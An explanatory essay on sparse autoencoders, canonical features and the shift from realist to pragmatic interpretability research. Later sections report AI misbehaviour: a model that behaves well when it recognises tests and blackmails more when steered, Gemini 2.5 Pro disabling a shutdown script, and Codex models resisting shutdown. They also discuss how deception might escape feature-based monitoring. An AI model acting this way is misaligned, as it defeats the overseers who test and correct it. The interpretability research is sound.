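# Whether sparse autoencoders need canonical features to be useful

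## Sparse autoencoders and what it would mean for their features to be canonical

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts that a person can name. It is a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Training an SAE produces a dictionary, a long list of directions called latents. Many latents switch on for one recognisable kind of input, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Some researchers hoped that the dictionary would be canonical, meaning that it would be the model's own set of variables, unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Others treat it as a tool and ask what people can do with it.

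### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations per token, so each token becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space.

A neuron in a language model seems rarely to stand for just one thing, so we can't simply read off what the model represents neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer model at the AI company Anthropic and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Vision models have such neurons too, and the classic example responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. When one is highly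 active, we can't tell from its activation alone which of its triggers is present.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents. Each feature gets its own direction in the activation space instead of its own neuron. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another in n dimensions, but the number that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Because the angles are not exact, features interfere with each other. When one is active, features in neighbouring directions appear slightly active too. Sparsity limits this interference because most features are absent from most texts, so two features that would interfere rarely occur together.

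Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied how often each feature was present. When features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

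They also warned that it was very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones. Superposition may not fully explain polysemanticity either. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) presents it as one hypothesised cause, and Bricken and colleagues describe another. If a single on-off neuron receives one of four mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by its own next token, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) when the neuron fires for only one input and ln 2 (about 0.7) when it fires for two. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two inputs, even though nothing is in superposition.

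### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, and only a few are active at a time, it may be possible to recover them from the activations alone. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder turns an activation vector x, with n numbers, into m latent activations, where m is usually much larger than n. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as follows:

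f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_enc computes a score for one latent, and the bias b_enc shifts that score up or down. The function σ keeps the result sparse and non-negative; a common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a fixed offset b_dec. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small:

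L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error. S penalizes using many latents or using them strongly, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. For S, Bricken and colleagues used the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations when they are non-negative. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input. Some designs also add a term to the loss to revive latents that never activate. The average number of latents active on one input is the SAE's L0.

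A made-up example with three-dimensional activations and four latents shows the arithmetic. Suppose each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction, b_dec is zero, and people have already labelled the latents. A token from a report on the French Open tennis tournament has the activation vector x = (2.0, 1.0, 0.1).

| Latent | Direction | Score along direction | Bias | Activation after ReLU |
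| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| France | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Past tense | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Cookery | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1.8 times the tennis direction to 0.8 times the France direction and gets x̂ = (1.8, 0.8, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.09. The activations of the two active latents sum to 2.6, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.26 and the total loss is 0.35. The bias removes the cookery score of 0.4, which is interference caused by the cookery direction's partial overlap with tennis. The same kind of bias also removes the weak past-tense signal, which may have been real. Whatever the SAE discards in this way becomes part of the reconstruction error.

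In practice, SAEs learn all their directions by minimising the loss, rather than being given them. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs this way on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

### How a latent gets its label

Training gives a latent a direction but no label. To find one, a researcher collects the texts on which the latent is most active, looks for what they share, and tests the resulting guess. Bricken and colleagues guessed that one latent represented Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% at its higher activations. However, the latent was inactive on some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", and a different latent was active on them instead.

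They also checked whether the model used the pattern the latent detected. An SAE is trained only on activations, so a latent could reflect a pattern in the training text that the model doesn't use. When the team set the latent to zero, the model predicted Arabic characters less well, and when they held it at its maximum, the model's output shifted to match the label. SAE training doesn't take into account a latent's effect on the model's output, so this is a fairly independent check.

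Dictionaries have far too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models now do most of the labeling. One model reads texts on which a latent has high and low activations and proposes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in new texts, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give examples of labels from dictionaries trained on news headlines and on speeches in the US Congress: "Cats or cat-related topics", "Postal Service or postal reform", "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". The scores can be misleading for rare latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in ten thousand. A random sample of test texts will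 probably contain neither, in which case the test cannot detect that a label naming only one of them is wrong.

### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, with no rival versions; complete, including every feature needed to explain the network; and atomic, with no unit that divides into smaller ones. The hope that SAEs might find such a set goes back at least to Bricken and colleagues, who conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that the method would return if dictionary size were unlimited. They left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

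A dictionary can lack any one of the three properties and still have the other two. Two of the cases here use Leask and colleagues' network, which represents three colours and three shapes.

Atomicity fails if the dictionary has nine latents, one for each coloured shape, such as "blue square" or "red circle". Each latent combines a colour and a shape, which the network represents separately. The dictionary still covers every input, and if only one latent may be active at a time, every training run will find the same nine latents.

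Completeness fails if the dictionary has room for only five latents and triangles are rare. Every run then returns latents for red, green, blue, circle and square. None of these latents can be split further, but no latent represents triangles.

To see how uniqueness could fail, suppose instead that a network stores positions on a map as two numbers. One SAE describes them by a north-south and an east-west direction, and another by the two diagonals. Either pair recovers every position. If all positions are equally common, neither pair is simpler, because north-east can be described as a combination of north and east, but north can just as well be described as a combination of north-east and north-west. Both SAEs then give a complete list of equally basic features, and nothing about the network makes one list more correct than the other.

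The loss function does not require latents to be atomic, and it can favour compound ones. If x is exactly (2, 1, 0) in the invented model, the tennis and France latents can reconstruct it with activations of 2 and 1, which sum to 3. A single "French tennis" latent pointing the same way as x could reconstruct it equally well with an activation of about 2.24, and so with a lower penalty. An SAE with spare dictionary entries can therefore reduce its loss by learning the compound latent, even though that latent adds no information. This is called feature composition, and it means that a larger dictionary may not always be a step towards a canonical one.

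There is also pressure in the other direction, toward separate latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares a dictionary of latents to a vocabulary. Someone who has always seen trees beside sidewalks could save effort with the word "sidewalktree". But if they then saw a tree by itself, they would need a second invented word to subtract the sidewalk, and would have done better with "tree" and "sidewalk" from the start. The strength of this pressure depends on the data. If two features always occur together, no method that uses only activations can separate them.

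Leask and colleagues concluded from experiments on two language models that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they were unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Their definition of canonical is all or nothing, but real dictionaries vary in how many features they miss and in what share of their features are compounds. A dictionary's failure to be canonical may therefore matter a great deal for some purposes and very little for others.

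### What "needed" can mean

Zhang and Wang complain that researchers invoke properties such as uniqueness and completeness without first saying what function the features are meant to serve. The complaint seems fair, and any answer has to begin with the uses that people have in mind:

- Detecting a known concept: the researcher names the concept beforehand, for instance whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and uses latents to find the texts that contain it.
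- Steering: the researcher raises or lowers a latent while the model runs, in order to change what it writes.
- Removing knowledge: the researcher suppresses the latents tied to a subject, such as hazardous biology, so that the model can no longer draw on it.
- Discovering unknown concepts: the researcher has an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline, and searches the dictionary for concepts that predict it.
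- Tracing computations: the researcher follows which latents influence which others while the model adds two numbers or completes a rhyme.
- Certifying absence: the researcher tries to show that a model has no feature, or no mechanism, of a given kind, such as one for deliberate deception.

The claim that SAEs "need" canonical features for these purposes has at least three readings, which call for different evidence.

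The Arabic-script latent is a counterexample to the *any-use reading*, the claim that a dictionary that is not canonical is useless. The latent picked out Arabic text with high precision, but its dictionary was incomplete, recovering only 79% of its layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Leask and colleagues also reject the any-use reading, and say that SAEs may be useful tools even if they never find canonical units.

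However, a few lines of code that look up character codes would pick out Arabic text better than an SAE. On the *advantage reading*, SAEs need canonical features to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model directly or training a linear probe, which is a classifier that detects a labelled concept directly from the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that simple methods matched or beat SAEs on several detection tasks. These results alone do not show that canonical features would have helped. As Peng, Movva and colleagues point out, an SAE's reconstruction carries less information than the original activations, which a probe uses directly. A canonical dictionary would have the same disadvantage if it had any reconstruction error. Testing the advantage reading requires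 comparing better dictionaries with worse ones to see whether the gap to the simple method closes as dictionaries improve.

On the *guarantee reading*, SAEs need canonical features to support conclusions about everything a model does or does not represent. Elhage and colleagues argued that listing every feature in a network would bring us much closer to showing that it contains no mechanism for, say, manipulating people. Useful results elsewhere do not support such a conclusion, and a single missing feature can overturn it. For example, a researcher who searched the five-latent dictionary of colours and shapes for triangles would find none, but would be wrong to infer that the network does not represent them.

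## The realist view that a dictionary can list the model's own variables

On the realist view, a language model has its own set of features, and a good enough dictionary would recover it. Elhage and colleagues supplied the picture behind this view in 2022. They supposed that a layer stores several features at once by adding up their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + a_N g_N

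Here x is the activation vector, g₁ to g_N are the directions of the model's N features, and a₁ to a_N are their strengths, most of which are zero on any one input. An SAE's decoder adds up directions in the same way. The realist claim is that the g's belong to the model and would exist even if nobody had trained an SAE on it. A perfect dictionary would have exactly one latent for each g, and no others.

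### What the early papers claimed

Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their toy networks themselves, so they could check that superposition was the "ground truth" and not just a convenient reading. They suggested that a real model may be a noisy, compressed version of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. This fits their working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Under that definition, what counts as a feature depends on what large networks do, not on what researchers choose. But Elhage and colleagues thought it was too early to commit to any definition.

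A year later, Bricken and colleagues based their conjecture about an unlimited dictionary on the way latents split as dictionaries grew. The dictionary with 512 entries had one latent for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The one with 4,096 entries had three. One responded mainly to letters in base64 and another mainly to digits. The third followed no obvious rule, but the team eventually worked out that it responded to strings that decode to ordinary text. They had not been looking for that distinction, and it seems unlikely that anyone would have thought to train a probe for it. On the realist reading, the distinction was in the model all along, and the small dictionary had combined separate features into one latent. A small dictionary would then be a coarse summary of the true list, and finding the exact number of features would not matter much.

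Other splits were harder to interpret this way. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics or physics. The model may have that many features for "the", or it may have one feature for "the" and one for each subject, which the SAE merges because of its sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues thought the model itself probably does some of the merging, because a merged feature allows more precise predictions. In a physics text, separate features for "the" and for physics would partly favour any noun (such as "dog") and any physics word (such as "accelerates"), whereas a merged feature could favour "electron" without favouring the other two.

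Both explanations are realist, but they have different implications for large dictionaries. A larger dictionary brings researchers closer to the true list if the model's features are as narrow as "the" in physics text, but takes them further from it if the model has only the broad features and the dictionary has more entries than the model has features.

The paper's best evidence that features are real came from a second model, which the team trained on the same data from a different random starting point. They trained an SAE on each model, and for every latent in one dictionary they found the latent in the other whose activations were most similar across about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model whose weights they had shuffled. Many of its latents responded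 to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the team could make little sense of the rest. So the latents seem to reflect something that models learn, not just patterns in the text. But the two dictionaries were far from identical, since half of the latents had no match better than 0.72. Some agreement was also likely anyway, because both models had learned from the same data.

When Bricken and colleagues announced these results, they called the next main obstacle "engineering rather than science". They estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for a single layer of 10,000 neurons.

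In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One latent responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on activations from text. The training loss fell predictably as the team used more compute, so it was reasonable to expect that using even more would lower the loss further.

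It is less clear whether a larger dictionary would also list the model's own variables more accurately. Templeton and colleagues had no gold-standard test of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss instead, but an SAE can lower its loss by learning compound latents. Larger dictionaries had a higher share of inactive latents, too. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary never activated, compared with 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of its 34 million latents active.

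### Why a canonical dictionary would be useful

Bricken and colleagues described the first step of mechanistic interpretability as finding "the correct components to analyze". If a dictionary lists those components, work on one task carries over to all the others. Suppose a team debugging a model finds and labels a latent for insecure code. With a canonical dictionary, a second team could watch that latent while the model is in use and a third could try turning it down, without redoing the labelling. If every team's SAE split insecure code into different latents, each team would have to start again or work out how its latents corresponded to everyone else's.

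Researchers who trace computations have a further reason to want fixed units. They describe a computation as a circuit, which is a set of features and their influence on one another. A dictionary with separate latents for "the" and for physics gives a different diagram of how the model predicts "electron" than a dictionary that merges the two into one latent. A realist expects one of these diagrams to be right. If neither dictionary is the correct one, it is hard to say which diagram shows how the model works.

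### Searching a complete list for dangerous features

The most ambitious use of a complete list of features is to show that a model will never do something, such as deliberately deceive people. Tests alone cannot show this because nobody can try every input. Elhage and colleagues called such a list a "universal quantifier" over the units of a network's computation, meaning it would let people make claims about all the units at once. They also hoped it would help with "unknown unknowns", since someone reading the whole list might find a danger nobody had thought to test for.

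Spelled out, the simplest version of the argument runs as follows:

1. The model does all its computing with features, and each feature has its own direction.
2. The dictionary has a latent for every one of these features.
3. People, or other models working for them, can tell what each latent represents.
4. The model can deceive people deliberately only if it has a feature for deceptive behaviour.
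5. A search of the dictionary finds no such feature.
6. Therefore, the model will not deliberately deceive people.

Elhage and colleagues saw a problem with this version. A model that represents the world well must also represent bad behaviour. It would need some representation of deception to follow the plot of a spy novel, for example, so the search would find a deception feature even in a harmless model. Templeton and colleagues did find latents related to lying, power-seeking and bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. They warned against reading too much into these, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

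Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested a subtler claim, that the model's deception features play no part in certain circuits. A model could then understand the spy novel, as long as these features did not influence, for example, how it reports its own work. To support such a claim, researchers would need to know how the features influence one another, in addition to having a list of them.

The argument depends on all three parts of canonicity. If the dictionary is incomplete, it may lack the deception feature. If its latents are not atomic, deception may be hidden inside a compound latent labelled "courtroom drama". If the dictionary is not unique, deception may be listed only in a different one, just as "north-east" in the earlier map example is listed in the dictionary of diagonals but not in the north-south and east-west dictionary.

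### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

In August 2024 Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, published a personal essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. It separates two claims that researchers often conflated: the weak claim that models represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong claim that they represent all, or the vast majority, that way. Smith thought the weak claim had considerable evidence and the strong one was much more speculative. The Arabic-script and Golden Gate Bridge latents support only the weak claim. SAEs can find only directions, so even millions of such latents would not show that a model represents all its features that way.

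Smith also identified a separate assumption, monosemanticity, which is that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. Together with the strong claim, it implies the strong feature hypothesis, that a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe everything the model does. Smith suspected that few researchers would defend this hypothesis outright, but argued that planning to search a complete list of features for dangers means assuming it.

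Smith argues against monosemanticity by asking what would count as a simple concept. Is "dog" simple, or is it a compound of all the breeds? If a model has features for both "dog" and "greyhound", which is more basic? A realist can reply that the question is about the model, not English, and that the model's own units are the basic ones whatever people would call them. I think that is a good reply, but it makes the units harder to interpret.

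A program that repeats a step may keep a counter of how many times the step has run. The counter is a definite variable, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a model had such a feature, a canonical dictionary would include it, but a researcher would probably find nothing in common among the texts that activate it most.

The meaning of a latent can also depend on where the model uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. But the texts that activated these latents most strongly in the full dataset suggested narrower roles. A single label for each latent would miss one of its roles.

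Smith's objection to the strong claim comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A spreadsheet represents a price explicitly, because one of its cells contains the price. A system represents something tacitly if it behaves as though it had the information but no part of it stores that information. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gave better results for A. The program must record its choice somewhere, but it may not record the reason anywhere. Someone who listed every feature in its network could still miss why it chose A.

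Deception could be tacit in the same way. Smith points out that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, although nothing inside them represents that goal and the behaviour comes from many separate habits. A model might likewise mislead people through many small habits, without a deception feature that triggers them. People who assume that deception requires its own feature would then be wrongly reassured, even with a canonical dictionary. Checking the circuits of the model's deception features would not help if the misleading behaviour did not involve those circuits.

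The chess example doesn't show that language models work like this. They have no separate search program, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. But anyone who wants a guarantee still has to rule out that possibility, which isn't necessary for finding examples of worrying features. Smith made the same distinction, and thought SAEs could be a useful research direction even if the strong claim was false.

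Smith also questions the idea of an unlimited dictionary, crediting Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, with observing that a wide enough SAE could learn one latent for each piece of training data. Such a dictionary would be complete in a sense, but it would only list examples without explaining anything. Something other than size therefore has to determine where splitting should stop. Smith reports that Anthropic's team speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features than their 34-million-entry dictionary had found, and worries that a longer list may not deepen understanding if it leaves out what the features do.

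### The replies, and what remains of realism

A commenter on Smith's essay doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a model with no complete set of feature directions from one that has a complete set but whose features people can't interpret. In both cases, researchers would see latents they could not label. Smith replied that a structure that clearly had a function in the model but could not be described in terms of single directions would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, and cited research showing that some features are not one-dimensional. For instance, a model might arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Defenders could widen the definition of a feature to include circles, but Smith thought that changes of this kind made the hypothesis too vague to test.

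In 2023, Bricken and colleagues suggested that some curved arrangements might have no unique description as a finite list of directions, and that this could be why latents kept splitting. If so, at least some of the model's variables are real, but a dictionary of single directions is the wrong way to list them.

The strong claim is about how a model stores its variables and allows the model to compute them nonlinearly, so the nonlinear layers of a language model, which another reader raised as a possible counterexample, do not contradict it. A different commenter argued that when a model has to make a yes-or-no decision about a property, the boundary between the two answers defines a direction perpendicular to it. This is a reason to expect directions for properties that the model makes decisions about, which is closer to the weak claim than to the strong one.

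Smith also noted that the strong claim seems to imply that if there is a true set of features, a wide enough or well-tuned SAE should settle on it, and its performance might visibly change when it does. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

Around the end of 2025, Smith looked back on the essay and thought its title should have said that the hypothesis *is* wrong. The review describes the strong view as one that was extremely widespread among interpretability researchers but is now much less so. It is hard to check how many people held it because, as Smith also observes, they rarely wrote it down.

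Weaker forms of realism remain. One holds that a model stores its variables mainly as directions, without claiming that people can understand them. Smith finds this more defensible than the original view but is still sceptical of it. It would give researchers fixed units for tracing circuits, but not a list they could search for deception, because they might not recognise the feature. Smith accepts another form, the weak claim that many features are directions. This is enough to justify looking for a particular feature, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that it is absent. The most explicit attempt to revive atomic features is a 2026 theory by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, which ties the existence of separate features to how concepts occur together in the data.

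## The pragmatic view and the change in laboratory priorities

On the pragmatic view, a dictionary is worth having if it helps people do something, whether or not its latents are the model's own variables. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs, and argued for it in two posts in 2025. Lewis Smith, whose essay had questioned the strong feature hypothesis, was a joint first author of the March post.

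### The argument of March 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues started from the problem that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Latents show far more structure than chance would produce, but typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, will activate some that don't fit any crisp description. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, and feature absorption means that general latents fail to activate in some cases where more specific ones activate instead. The team thought it clear that existing SAEs were far from finding a canonical set of concepts. They doubted that better designs would remove every flaw, and did not know whether such a set exists.

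The team then asked which goals require canonical features. Someone who wants to debug a strange failure, or to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, may not need every feature. A decent approximation of the model's computation might be enough. This makes canonical features less important, but researchers are left without a way to tell whether their approximation is decent.

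The team decided to look for results now, reasoning that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already let people do something they can't easily do by other means. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and on which SAEs could plausibly have an edge. They would then compare the SAE with well-implemented simple methods. Even if the SAE did worse, the task would still be useful as a test for later SAEs.

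The inference from "useful later" to "useful today" is the most open to doubt, since some tools are of little use until they are nearly finished. Someone who wants a complete list of features to rule out deception would expect few results along the way. The inference is more convincing for detection and steering, where a partly correct dictionary should already provide some of the benefit.

The team tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and classifiers built from SAE latents did worse than linear probes. Smith and colleagues offered two possible explanations, among others. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the SAE correctly had no latent for it and the probe had found a useful mixture of many features. Or the model may have the feature and the SAE failed to learn it. A realist would want to know which is true, because only the second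 counts against the SAE. The team didn't need to know, because the probe worked better under either explanation.

### What the team decided, and what it did not claim

The team said this experiment alone would not have changed its plans. But other groups were reporting negative results for probing, steering and removing knowledge, and the few clear wins over simple methods mostly came from narrow or contrived tasks, such as recognising regular expressions (patterns used to search text). Any single failure was weak evidence, since nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs best. Still, Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, compelling successes should be easier to find. They gave basic SAE research lower priority "for the moment" and speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in it.

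The team explicitly denied that SAEs are useless or that nobody should work on them. SAEs had quickly revealed misleading patterns in its own data, such as differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts. The team thought it could have found these without SAEs given more time, but it expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring unexplained failures. It also admitted that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones, which makes it hard to predict what future SAEs will be able to do.

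Smith and colleagues advised researchers who continued to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding and fixing the flaws that limit SAEs on real tasks. They also suggested that people who give up on canonical units and only want a useful tool may do better with a slightly worse SAE that takes much less compute to train.

### Proxy tasks and the simplest method

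In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the argument from SAEs to the whole field. Neel Nanda's team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

The post recommends choosing a real goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. A proxy is good if success on it would make the researchers believe that they had moved closer to the goal.

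Its main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In this example, the real goal is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

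Lindsey's team got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The Google DeepMind researchers wrote that, while they were working on SAEs, they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. However, SAEs did not beat the simple method. Nanda was blunter in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and called the pursuit of near-complete understanding useless for this problem. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that the direction may have contained some misalignment of its own, so that subtracting it caused bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they considered this unlikely.

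The post's other main recommendation is to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The team had done this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down partway through, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and the team ended the investigation. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

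This rule allows a more complex method if simple ones have failed and it does better on a task that matters. The rule also applies to ambitious research, which the team thought people should judge by its results on tasks, not by how closely its reconstructions match a model's activations.

### Why reconstruction error was a poor guide

The team's harshest criticism was of its own work in 2024. It had taken up SAEs in the hope of getting an interpretable representation of any activation, but felt that it learned little about whether this was possible in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. It mostly measured progress by approximation error at a given sparsity. One such measure, for SAEs with the same L0, is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. New designs kept reducing the error. Zero error would be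 ideal but seemed unrealistic, and the team did not know how low the error had to be for any particular use, or what people could do with an SAE that had a given error.

Suppose two SAEs each have an L0 of 50, but one preserves 90% of a layer's contribution to the model's predictions and the other preserves 93%. A researcher who wants to detect deception needs to know whether either one preserves the relevant signal. This score combines that signal with grammar, spelling and everything else that helps predict the next token. If deception rarely affects the next token, an SAE could lose the signal entirely and still score almost as well.

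The measure should also have worried realists, because compound latents like "French tennis" can improve a dictionary's score at a given sparsity while making the dictionary less atomic. According to the December post, larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so the remaining error is not just noise.

The team learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable latents would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. However, researchers had used SAEs to find things they were not looking for, such as latents that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering the unexpected, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a labelled dataset for it.

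### Objections to working from proxy tasks

Researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. The team acknowledges this problem in the December post, with the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would score well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways that researchers could do well on the proxy without making progress on the goal, and to change the proxy when they find one. The team saw this problem in a test it otherwise praised, in which researchers had to find a goal that others had secretly trained into a model. The researchers had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. It is unclear whether those solutions would work on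 a real hidden goal.

A proxy can also mislead because today's models are easy to study. One commenter on the post gave the example of prefilling, where a researcher writes the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This may work only because current models don't check for it. The commenter suggested training test models to do so. A co-author of the post replied that such models are good for testing a narrow prediction, but preferred to study problems that arise in real models. If the commenter is right, some of the simple methods that now outperform SAEs may not continue to do so. For instance, reading the chain of thought is a strong baseline only while it faithfully reflects the model's reasoning.

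Another objection is that important discoveries come from curiosity and can't be planned backwards from a goal. A commenter named Richard asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the benefits of their theories before inventing them. The post had already accepted that undirected research may well produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, though its authors disagree about how much. But they believe curiosity already attracts more researchers to such work than its value justifies. They recommend limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks, after which researchers can choose to continue if they see signs of progress.

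Another commenter, Rohin, replied to Richard that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental approaches. Richard clarified that most of the criticism was aimed at other parts of AI safety, and that interpretability was one of only two areas that seemed robustly good. Richard worried that pragmatic research would drift from trying to understand intelligence towards engineering fixes or producing evidence to persuade politicians. Rohin thought that engineering work substantially reduces risk on average, even though any of it could backfire. Richard was not confident that it helps at all, and neither persuaded the other.

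The Sonnet 4.5 example supports Richard's side more than the post's general advice might suggest. According to the post, the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. In this case, a team that set out to maximise the rate of misbehaviour would have spoiled the measurement. Google DeepMind accepts that this style works for Lindsey's team, but attributes its success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. Bau (2025) also answered Nanda, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *In Defense of Curiosity* compares the field's situation to a transformation in Venetian glassmaking in the 17th century.

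Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, also worries that task scores will crowd out understanding. He argues that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that treat the model as a black box and so avoid the overhead of interpreting it. Research then survives by winning that comparison, even if other work would have taught people more about the model. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, a newer method that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. It might describe a model as thinking about being evaluated when the activations contain no such thing. Yogesh asks researchers to be honest about whether they are pursuing understanding or a score, but doesn't call pragmatic research useless.

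The partial answer in the December post was that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and anyone can check whether it does. This works well for individual claims, but it is harder to see how it would work for the realist's claim that a dictionary is complete. Researchers could plant several hidden goals in a model and count how many they find by searching the dictionary, but finding all of them would not show that the dictionary also contains the features nobody planted.

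### SAEs at the three laboratories in 2026

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has kept to its decision to move most of its effort away from SAEs, which it made after mainly negative results on practical tasks. The team now works on probes and has helped add them to Google's defences against misuse of its models. It also investigates suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model had harmful intentions, and has studied agents that look for differences between two models.

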